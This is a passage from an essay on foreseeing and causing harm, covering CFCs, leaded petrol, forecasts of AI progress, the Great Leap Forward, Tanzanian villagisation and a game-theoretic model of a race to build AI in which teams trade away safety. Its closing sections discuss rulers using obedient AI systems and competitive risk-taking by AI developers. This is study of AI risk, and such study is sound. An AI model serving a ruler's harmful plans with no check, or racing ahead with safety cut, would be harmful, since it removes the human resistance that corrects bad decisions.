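Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks of these gases killed people. Midgley's team wanted a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic, and found one among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1930 he demonstrated both properties to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in aerosol sprays, foams and air conditioners.

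CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, which is also why they last long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. In the simplest reaction cycle, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, releasing the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine can then repeat the cycle, one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

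Midgley's team could not have worked out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of how the layer forms in 1930, the same year Midgley demonstrated CFCs. Even in 1973, James Lovelock, who had invented an instrument sensitive enough to detect CFCs in ordinary air, reported that they were present over the Atlantic and posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the threat to ozone the next year. On the four grades of intent, the first 44 years of CFCs are a clear case of harm that people looked for and missed.

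CFC production became harder to excuse after 1974. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger, then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence was not good enough. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third, which no model had predicted. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the depleted region and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high. Someone who opposed controls between 1974 and 1985 may have honestly doubted the theory, but continuing after the flights meant accepting a known harm.

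Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had finished analysing the aircraft data. At first it required only that rich countries halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But the treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 until it amounted to a ban. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that every country has now ratified it. Agreement was easier because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop and sell substitutes, and because the people at risk of skin cancer included voters in the countries that had to act.

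According to the latest full ozone assessment, from 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by around 2066 over the Antarctic if present policies continue. The next full report is scheduled for release at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a site run by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. In September 2026 the Antarctic hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, whereas the 2025 hole had been one of the smallest since 1992. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes the difference to weather, because unusually strong polar winds prolonged the loss. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting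 material as in 2000.

Estimates of the harm avoided come from models of a world without the treaty. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates that the treaty will prevent 443 million skin cancer cases and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These figures assume that nobody would have acted later without a treaty, which is doubtful because a large rise in skin cancer would have been hard to ignore. The treaty has also helped the climate, because CFCs and some of their replacements are strong greenhouse gases. The WMO expects an amendment that phases down one group of replacements to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

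Leaded petrol has a worse history. Midgley discovered that tetraethyl lead stops engines from "knocking", or burning fuel unevenly. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison. In October 1922, before the first sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead dust from exhausts could threaten public health along busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that streets would probably contain too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done experiments to find out. Midgley's group knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, but General Motors could not control its supply with a patent.

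In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after inhaling the lead additive, and dozens more fell ill. Sales stopped in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. It examined 252 men in Ohio over several months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use over a longer time might produce different results and asked for further studies. Companies with a stake in leaded petrol paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

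Independent evidence about leaded petrol came late. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Lead paint and pipes were other possible sources, but a national survey in the late 1970s showed that Americans' blood lead fell by more than a third as refiners cut the lead in petrol. The American phase-out had begun in that decade partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on smog. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

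Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. A 2011 study that the United Nations often cites estimated that the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. Both studies extrapolated from blood lead to outcomes with many other causes, so their figures are better guides to the scale of the harm than to its exact size.

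People involved with leaded petrol differed in whether they looked for harm and what they knew about it. The 1925 committee looked for harm but missed it because its study was too short. Many who sold or bought leaded petrol in later decades probably believed the official reassurance. But the companies had been warned before they sold any, had an alternative, and controlled most of the research that could have settled the question. They began by not looking for harm and later knew about it and accepted it.

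Leaded petrol and CFCs are each a counterexample to one half of Collingridge's dilemma. The need to change leaded petrol could have been foreseen while change was still easy. The harm from CFCs was discovered when the whole world was already using them, and governments still got rid of them. How hard a technology is to replace depends on the substitutes and who profits from them, as well as on how long the technology has been in use.

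### How well people foresaw AI

Many people wrote down their forecasts about AI, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared them with the forecasts.

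Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

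The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The four poor forecasts about AI are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four questions depend on how fast AI improves in general, and a forecaster who was wrong about that would get all of them wrong. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so people don't always underestimate new technology. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount.

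Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but not by enough to show an advantage over extrapolating the trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk, so we can't use it to decide whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists about that risk.

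Mathematics was a harder test of foresight in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the start of that year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. The median was about 20% for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 40% for 2030, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said that a solution might be close.

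Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts AI's progress in mathematics during 2026. In May an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known geometrical conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in about 2050. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent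 groups certified the proof by computer the next day.

The panel's question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute recognises the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland suspected that this rule had lowered the forecasts. But the rule doesn't explain Tao's guess or the reaction of Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician. Keating told the Hindustan Times (2026), in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, that he had never expected to see even October's weaker version of the result in his lifetime.

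Some observers have revised their views of AI as a whole. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research, like the mathematics AI is best at, has well-defined problems and results that a computer can check. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI companies care less about theory than about whether a method works.

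Patel's change of mind shows how far a well-informed person's expectations can move within three months, much less time than a legislature usually needs to pass a law, though his new forecast could still be wrong. Other forecasters remain far apart. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The expert panel's timeline is longer. In June 2026, its median member expected the panel to agree in 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, if it ever does so this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

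These forecasts all concern what AI will be able to do and when. Foreseeing harm also requires knowing what will happen if people build or release a system, and what would happen if they didn't. Nobody has a good record of answering such conditional questions about AI. AI systems may eventually help answer them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when researchers tested it about a year earlier, and in November 2026 experts still thought it trailed top superforecasters on them.

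### When "it will backfire" is only a slogan

Reading about disasters like these may make people suspicious of every attempt to improve anything. The economist Albert Hirschman warned against this in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that, over two centuries, opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for all men and of the welfare state had all argued that the reform would produce the opposite of what its supporters wanted. Hirschman called this the perversity thesis. English critics of poor relief said that it created poverty by rewarding idleness, and American critics of welfare repeated the claim in the 1980s.

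Hirschman doesn't deny that reforms can backfire, but he thinks people make this argument too readily, partly because they enjoy showing that do-gooders are fools. A side effect usually cancels only part of a reform's benefit, and some side effects are welcome. He is similarly suspicious of reform's supporters, who have stock arguments of their own, such as the claim that disaster will follow if nobody acts.

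Showing that a well-meant policy had harmful effects takes evidence as well as a plausible mechanism. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars would encourage more dangerous driving, so safety rules might save few lives or none. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states before and after they made seat belts compulsory, they found fewer deaths and no significant sign of riskier driving. The evidence does show harm from "Scared Straight" programmes, which take teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Several American trials assigned teenagers to the visits at random, and when Anthony Petrosino and colleagues combined the results, those who had gone were more likely to offend afterwards than those who had not.

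In both cases the researchers compared what happened with a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and they measured the total effect. The wells of Bangladesh are harder to judge by that standard. They certainly poisoned many people, but they also spared others from diseases carried by dirty water, so it is uncertain whether they did more harm than good.

If the whole world adopts a technology at once, nobody can compare the result with a world that went without it. The nearest substitute is to check the proposed mechanism piece by piece. Other scientists could check Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs by testing the chlorine reactions in a laboratory and looking for the products in the stratosphere. A warning about AI deserves more weight if its mechanism appears in existing systems and grows stronger as they improve, and less if it rests only on the idea that ambitious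 plans tend to go wrong.

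## Plans to improve a whole society, and whether their makers meant well

In some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century, a government had taken charge of a whole society to improve it, whereas nobody was in charge of the spread of leaded petrol or cheap chicken. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott tried to explain why so many "well-intended schemes to improve the human condition" ended so badly. His examples include Soviet collective farms, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of farmers in Tanzania.

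### Scott's four conditions

Scott argues that a full-scale disaster needs four conditions at once. One is that officials have simplified society enough to manage it from an office. States introduced fixed surnames, standard weights and land registers because they could not easily tax or conscript people they couldn't identify. Such records leave out whatever officials have no use for, and a powerful state can change the world to match its records. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony began doing this in the late eighteenth century. They valued a forest by the timber it would yield each year, and ignored the fruit, fodder, medicinal bark and grazing that villagers took from it. They then replaced mixed woods with straight rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce. The first crop grew very well, but later crops grew poorly because the foresters had also removed much of what kept the soil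 fertile. Spruces grow so slowly that the mistake took about a century to become clear.

Another condition is what Scott calls high modernism, an overconfident faith that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. He distinguishes it from science because its followers were uncritical and often judged a village or city by how orderly it looked. High modernism could lead to useful reforms where planners had to negotiate with parliaments and organised citizens. It became deadly only when combined with the last two conditions: an authoritarian state ready to impose the plan by force, and a society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

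These conditions allowed planners to act on a mistake. Scott argues that the plans themselves were mistaken because every plan leaves out informal knowledge that it depends on. Workers can bring a factory almost to a halt by following every rule exactly, because production relies on improvisations that no rulebook contains. Farmers know which of their fields flood and when the rains usually come. A planner who overrules them loses this knowledge. The planner also loses their warnings when the plan is failing, which they would be the first to notice, because a state that can force them to obey can usually force them to keep quiet.

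Scott chose schemes that failed, so his cases can't show how often such schemes fail. The conditions he describes also don't always lead to disaster. The Chinese government of the mid-1950s was already authoritarian and fond of mass campaigns, yet the country's death rate fell steadily from 1954 to 1957, according to *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of the famine that followed. The absence of opposition can help a state carry out a good plan quickly, but it also means nobody can stop a bad one.

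### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. He wanted China to outproduce Britain and to achieve communism before the Soviet Union did, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Party officials merged the country's farms into huge communes, where people worked without wages and ate in communal kitchens. The government had also banned people from trading food privately, storing their own grain and migrating. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) point out in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that these bans left people with only the state to rely on if the harvest was bad.

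The party set targets that no commune could meet, and an official who reported a disappointing crop risked punishment as a "rightist", an opponent of the revolution, so officials reported enormous crops. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million. Officials believed food was plentiful, so they sent millions of farmers from the fields to make steel and build dams, and many communal kitchens let people eat as much as they liked. The harvest then fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959 and 143 million in 1960.

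Each autumn the state collected grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and trade abroad for industrial equipment. In the 1959–60 season it took an unprecedented 39.7% of the crop, and even after it sold some back to the countryside, its net share was a record 28%. In *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of a collection of party documents, the political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013) calls this the major source of the famine. Village stores ran out in early 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

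False reports are only part of the explanation. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. People starved because the food was unevenly distributed. Death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person, a pattern found in no other years. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the state's practice of setting quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and demanding a larger share from more productive areas.

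As a simplified example, suppose the state wants to leave every farmer 250 kilograms of grain. It expects 500 kilograms per person in one region and 300 in another region of the same size, so it sets quotas of 250 and 50. Then both harvests are a quarter smaller than expected. The richer region grows 375 kilograms per person and keeps 125 after meeting its quota, while the poorer one grows 225 and keeps 175. If a person needs 140 kilograms to survive, people in the richer region starve, although the average of 150 would have been enough for everyone.

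Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine's deaths. It requires only a government that can't adjust a quota when a harvest fails, so it can happen without false reports or ill will. That leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes. James Kung and Shuo Chen, for example, attribute about 16% to the political radicalism of officials.

The government could have lowered the quotas sooner if news of the hunger had reached people able to act on it. Local officials worked hard to suppress such news. Bernstein mentions six cases in which investigators found that local authorities had intercepted letters to Mao or to senior party committees. In Guizhou, a county party secretary ordered the police to hold back 100 letters. One came from an official in the party's propaganda department, who had written about inflated harvest figures and mass starvation.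 The authorities publicly humiliated him and sent him to do hard labour. In Shizhu County in Sichuan, some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints.

The lies also led to violence. Officials who had reported imaginary grain could not deliver it, so they searched for grain that peasants were supposedly hiding. In Shizhu, county leaders had their subordinates tortured to make them find the grain, and those subordinates went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who took no part in the beatings was a rightist.

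Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010), with Judith Banister's 30 million (1987) in between. Researchers have to estimate both how many people died and how many would have died anyway, and they disagree about both. Death rates also varied greatly by province. According to figures that Bernstein quotes, about 69 in every 1,000 people died in Anhui in 1960, but only 12 in Shaanxi, close to the national average of 11 before the Leap.

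### The campaign against sparrows

While reorganising farms, the party also tried to exterminate sparrows. Farmers had told Mao in 1955 that the birds ate their grain, and he put them on a list of "four pests" with rats, flies and mosquitoes. As VoxDev notes, the idea was not irrational on its face. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that attack crops, which can make up 70–80% of a young sparrow's diet. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import birds. Zhu asked for more research before anyone decided whether sparrows did more harm than good.

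Mao went ahead with the campaign against sparrows. In 1958 and 1959 people tore down nests, smashed eggs, and banged pots and pans to keep the birds from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows.

Historians had long suspected that the campaign made the famine worse, and Frank and colleagues tried to measure by how much. Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so the team used modern birdwatchers' sightings to work out which environmental conditions suit sparrows, then scored each county on those conditions. They took harvest figures from local histories of 610 rural counties, which committees had compiled in the 1990s, when there was no longer any political reason to exaggerate. They then compared how harvests changed after 1957 in counties that suited sparrows well and counties that suited them badly. If killing sparrows did no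 harm, harvests in the two groups should have changed similarly.

Between 1958 and 1961, counties lost an extra 5.3% of their rice and 8.7% of their wheat for each standard deviation increase in their suitability for sparrows. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, showed no such loss. The researchers calculate that the campaign to kill sparrows caused 19.6% of the crop losses during the famine.

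In the same counties, the government raised grain quotas as harvests fell, probably because planners expected the campaign to increase yields. As late as 1960, a vice premier said that crops were growing steadily now that the sparrows had almost gone. Frank and colleagues estimate that the campaign led to about 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of the famine's total, but they doubt that it would have killed so many under more sensible quotas.

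The evidence on crops is stronger than the evidence on deaths. Most of the extra deaths occurred in 1960, and the team's main measure of suitability shows no statistically clear increase in deaths across 1958 to 1961 as a whole. A cruder comparison, between the better-suited and worse-suited halves of counties, shows about five more deaths per thousand people each year in the better-suited half. Nobody kept county records of insect outbreaks, so the link between fewer sparrows and more pests depends on eyewitness accounts and general ecology. The national totals also assume that the harm grew in proportion to a county's suitability.

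The scientists eventually persuaded Mao. In November 1959 the Academy's party secretary sent him a report on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 Mao told officials to stop killing the birds and to put bedbugs on the list of pests instead. China reportedly had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

Mao almost certainly expected the sparrow campaign to produce more food. Merton might have blamed his mistake on the "imperious immediacy of interest", since Mao was so eager to save the grain that sparrows ate that he didn't wait to find out what else they ate. Experts had told him where to look for harm and he did not look, so on the four grades of intent this is harm that someone did not look for.

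### Did Mao want people to suffer?

The sparrows and the quotas support the view that people can do enormous harm without evil intent. The rival explanation is that China had a malevolent ruler. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, including the Great Leap. They cite biographers who report that Mao gave detailed instructions for torture and enjoyed watching it. Several China scholars have criticised one of these biographies, by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, for its use of sources. Althaus and Baumann also warn that correlation is not causation, and that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm.

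Mao's remarks about the famine are mixed evidence of whether he meant well. At a party conference in March 1959, he said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein thinks he was exaggerating for effect, and the historian Anthony Garnaut argues that he meant cutting the number of industrial projects. Mao had shown concern about 40,000 deaths from starvation in Yunnan in October 1958, and shortly after the conference he worried about 25 million people at risk. Whatever he meant, some of his subordinates may have taken his words as permission. In one Sichuan commune where 14.5% of the members had died, the party secretary said that "a few dead is nothing".

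Mao's conduct later in 1959, which Bernstein examined in an earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), is harder to excuse. In late 1958 Mao condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, and he recognised that political pressure on those officials was a major cause. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a meeting in Lushan. Mao purged him, started a harsh new campaign against rightists and revived the policies he had condemned a few months before. Bernstein concludes that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned because he wanted to achieve extreme ideological and economic goals. Mao may never have wanted anyone to starve, but by then he knew of the harm and accepted it, so it would be wrong to describe him as well-meaning.

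Mao's character alone can't explain why people in Anhui died at more than five times the rate of people in Shaanxi, since he ruled both provinces. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) uses county records to dispute the view that Mao and the party leadership were squarely to blame, but grants that their zeal contributed significantly. Mao's personality better explains why the whole country was at such risk than who died.

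Althaus and colleagues have since put more weight on ideas than on personality. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, they define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including violence. They consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and they attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. Fanaticism fits China in 1959 better than sadism does. Officials treated starving peasants as enemies hiding grain, and honest reports as treason. A fanatic may also sincerely want a better world and think almost any sacrifice worthwhile, which makes the line between good and evil intent less clear.

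Althaus and colleagues counted only intentional mass killing and left out accidental famines, so these figures do not measure what share of all harm is intentional. They did so because deliberate killings reveal what people ultimately want. They argue that a civilisation with extremely advanced technology would have so much control over the world that the values of its most powerful members would largely determine what happened, and accidents would matter less. Deaths from hunger and infectious disease have already fallen as technology has improved.

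They also think that the wish to inflict suffering is fairly common. In their survey of 1,084 people, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and answered related questions consistently. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. These percentages are imprecise because the survey averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and people may endorse a punishment in a questionnaire that they would never carry out.

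More control reduces accidents if the people who have it also know what is happening and care about it, but either condition can fail. The Great Leap gave the party more control over the countryside than any previous Chinese government had, while the party's knowledge of it got worse. Better technology has not improved the lives of broiler chickens, whose suffering is an accident that hardly anyone with power over them cares enough to prevent.

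### Tanzania under Nyerere

Tanzania tried to reorganise its countryside under a very different leader. Julius Nyerere, who governed until he stepped down voluntarily in 1985, was known for living modestly, and the Catholic Church has begun the process that could make him a saint. Most Tanzanian farmers lived in scattered homesteads. Nyerere wanted them to move into villages, where they could farm together and the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. In the 1960s he insisted that nobody should be forced to go, but few people moved, and in 1973 he made moving compulsory. According to Scott, officials relocated at least five million people, about a third of the population, over the next three years. In some places they burned down houses so that the owners could not return.

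The planners made the kind of mistakes we would expect from Scott's account. They often put villages along main roads, which suited officials, and about 60% of the new villages were on dry land unsuitable for permanent farming. Many farmers had to walk far to reach usable fields, and their knowledge of their old land was of little use on the new. Harvests fell, partly because of drought, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. The villages did make it easier to build schools, and many more children went to school. Villagisation caused a great deal of hardship, but there was no mass starvation, let alone a famine like China's.

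Nyerere's intentions probably account for some of the difference. His government bought grain abroad, whereas China kept exporting it in 1959 and 1960. In a review of his own policies published in 1977, Nyerere admitted that the results in agriculture had been very disappointing. Mao had purged Peng for a similar judgement on the Great Leap.

But Tanzania's government was also weaker, and it never took such a large share of farmers' crops. Farmers could slip away from the villages, smuggle crops across the border or work slowly, and Scott thinks these tactics did much to limit the damage. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much Nyerere's good will achieved by itself.

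China before and after Lushan is a closer comparison, because the leader and his goals stayed the same. In the winter of 1958–59, Mao heard about the hunger and eased the pressure on peasants. After he purged Peng, officials had strong reasons to hide bad news, and far more people died, though the harvest was also worse. John Gray, reviewing Dikötter's book in the New Statesman (2010), judges that changing course as late as the summer of 1959 could have limited the deaths to millions instead of tens of millions. In October 1960, Mao finally received a report that more than a million people in Xinyang prefecture, 14% of its population, had died from hunger and violence. He ordered investigations, and in 1961 the government reduced its demands for grain and sent food to the countryside.

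The economist Amartya Sen argues that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, because a government that faces elections and a free press would risk losing power if it ignored one. India, for example, has had nothing like China's famine since independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than the whole famine caused. Free criticism protects people better against sudden harms than against chronic ones, because newspapers report a sudden famine but give less coverage to malnutrition that is about as bad as it was last year.

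A ruler's intent is also connected to whether his mistakes get corrected, since Mao himself punished his critics. Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent leaders generally restrict information and take reckless risks, although they call the evidence fairly weak. If they are right, a cruel or vain ruler does much of his damage by frightening away the people who could correct him. A kind ruler who is sure enough of his plan may also frighten them away.

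### What advanced AI would change

Advanced AI could make simplified plans less necessary. Planners in 1958 worked with a few totals because no ministry could study every field. AI systems could read a report on each field, compare the report with satellite images and propose a different plan for every village. A well-meaning planner would lose much less local knowledge. But farmers never write down some of what they know, and if they fear punishment, they will lie to an AI system just as they would to a commune secretary. Automation can also apply a crude rule to more people. Governments have used it to demand repayment of welfare debts that people did not owe. A planner with bad intentions could use the same detailed records to find opponents.

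AI could make planners more careful or more confident. It might warn them about side effects, as Zhu Xi warned Mao about the sparrows, but a warning helps only if the planner listens. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be especially likely to ignore warning signs when they develop AI. Well-meaning planners may reasonably trust a system that has solved famous mathematical problems, but they may then trust its plan for a society just as much, even though a computer can check a proof but not whether such a plan will work.

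The most dangerous change could be in the state's power to impose a plan. Mao depended on millions of officials, and not all of them obeyed. In 1961 the party admitted that it had wrongly labelled about 2.5 million officials as rightists. Bernstein infers that many of them had refused to join in the violence or had opposed it in some other way. A ruler who could give orders to obedient AI systems would not need these officials. Without people who might refuse, a cruel ruler would meet less resistance, and even a kind ruler would lose one sign that something was wrong.

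Making AI reliably do what its user wants would not solve this problem. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully serves a fanatic. Holden Karnofsky, quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, says that some people would want to do nasty things even if they were better informed. Many Chinese officials refused some orders, and developers could instead train AI systems to do the same. But somebody would have to decide which orders the systems should refuse, and that person's mistakes would be hard to overrule.

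AI could strengthen or weaken a society's ability to resist. Citizens could use it to check official harvest figures against satellite images, or to organise and publicise complaints. But Tanzania's farmers had some power because the government needed their work and crops. If machines did most of the work, a government could ignore a strike. It could also monitor people far more thoroughly. The villagers of Shizhu could try to avoid the local censors by posting their letters in another county, but this would not work against a system that read every message in the country.

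## Competition between people who all want a good outcome

Several groups can cause a disaster that none of them planned, even if each would rather be safe. Each takes a risk to keep up with the others, and the others respond by taking more risks. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a small-scale example in 1973. Most players in the National Hockey League went without helmets, although many of them thought this was foolish. A player in a helmet saw slightly less than his opponents and looked less tough, so few wanted to be the first to wear one. One player said that if the league made everyone wear helmets, nobody would mind. In 1979 the league required helmets for new players.

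### A model of the race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this logic as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

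A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

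Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and no disaster happens, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases. Its expected value rises to about 0.54, while its careful rival's falls to about 0.41. The rival therefore has a reason to cut its own precautions, and both teams keep cutting until they reach a safety of 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would win more often, but its AI would fail so much more often that its expected value would fall. When both teams are at 0.5, half of all races end in disaster and each team's expected value is 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions.

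The same balance gives the general result for n teams. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to fail in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity and falls as skill becomes more important.

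Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in most cases. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will rarely win without taking risks with safety, and it has little to lose by taking them. A team's best choice is s = c/(en − e + 1), which is c/2 in the two-team example. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. If the leader sets its safety at s, the second team has to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake, and it will do so if s − Δ is greater than the s(1 − e) it gets from losing. The leader therefore can't set its safety above Δ/e without being overtaken, and that limit is close to zero when the two teams are nearly level.

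The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 75% |

Ignorance is safest in every column. When enmity is lower, however, full publicity can be safer than private knowledge, as the middle column shows.

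*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Working in pairs, 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but it also raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and falling behind made it more tempting. Neither their general taste for risk nor raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made a significant difference. The researchers found the effect of the opponent's behaviour only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so it needs a new test. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt people who had been careful.

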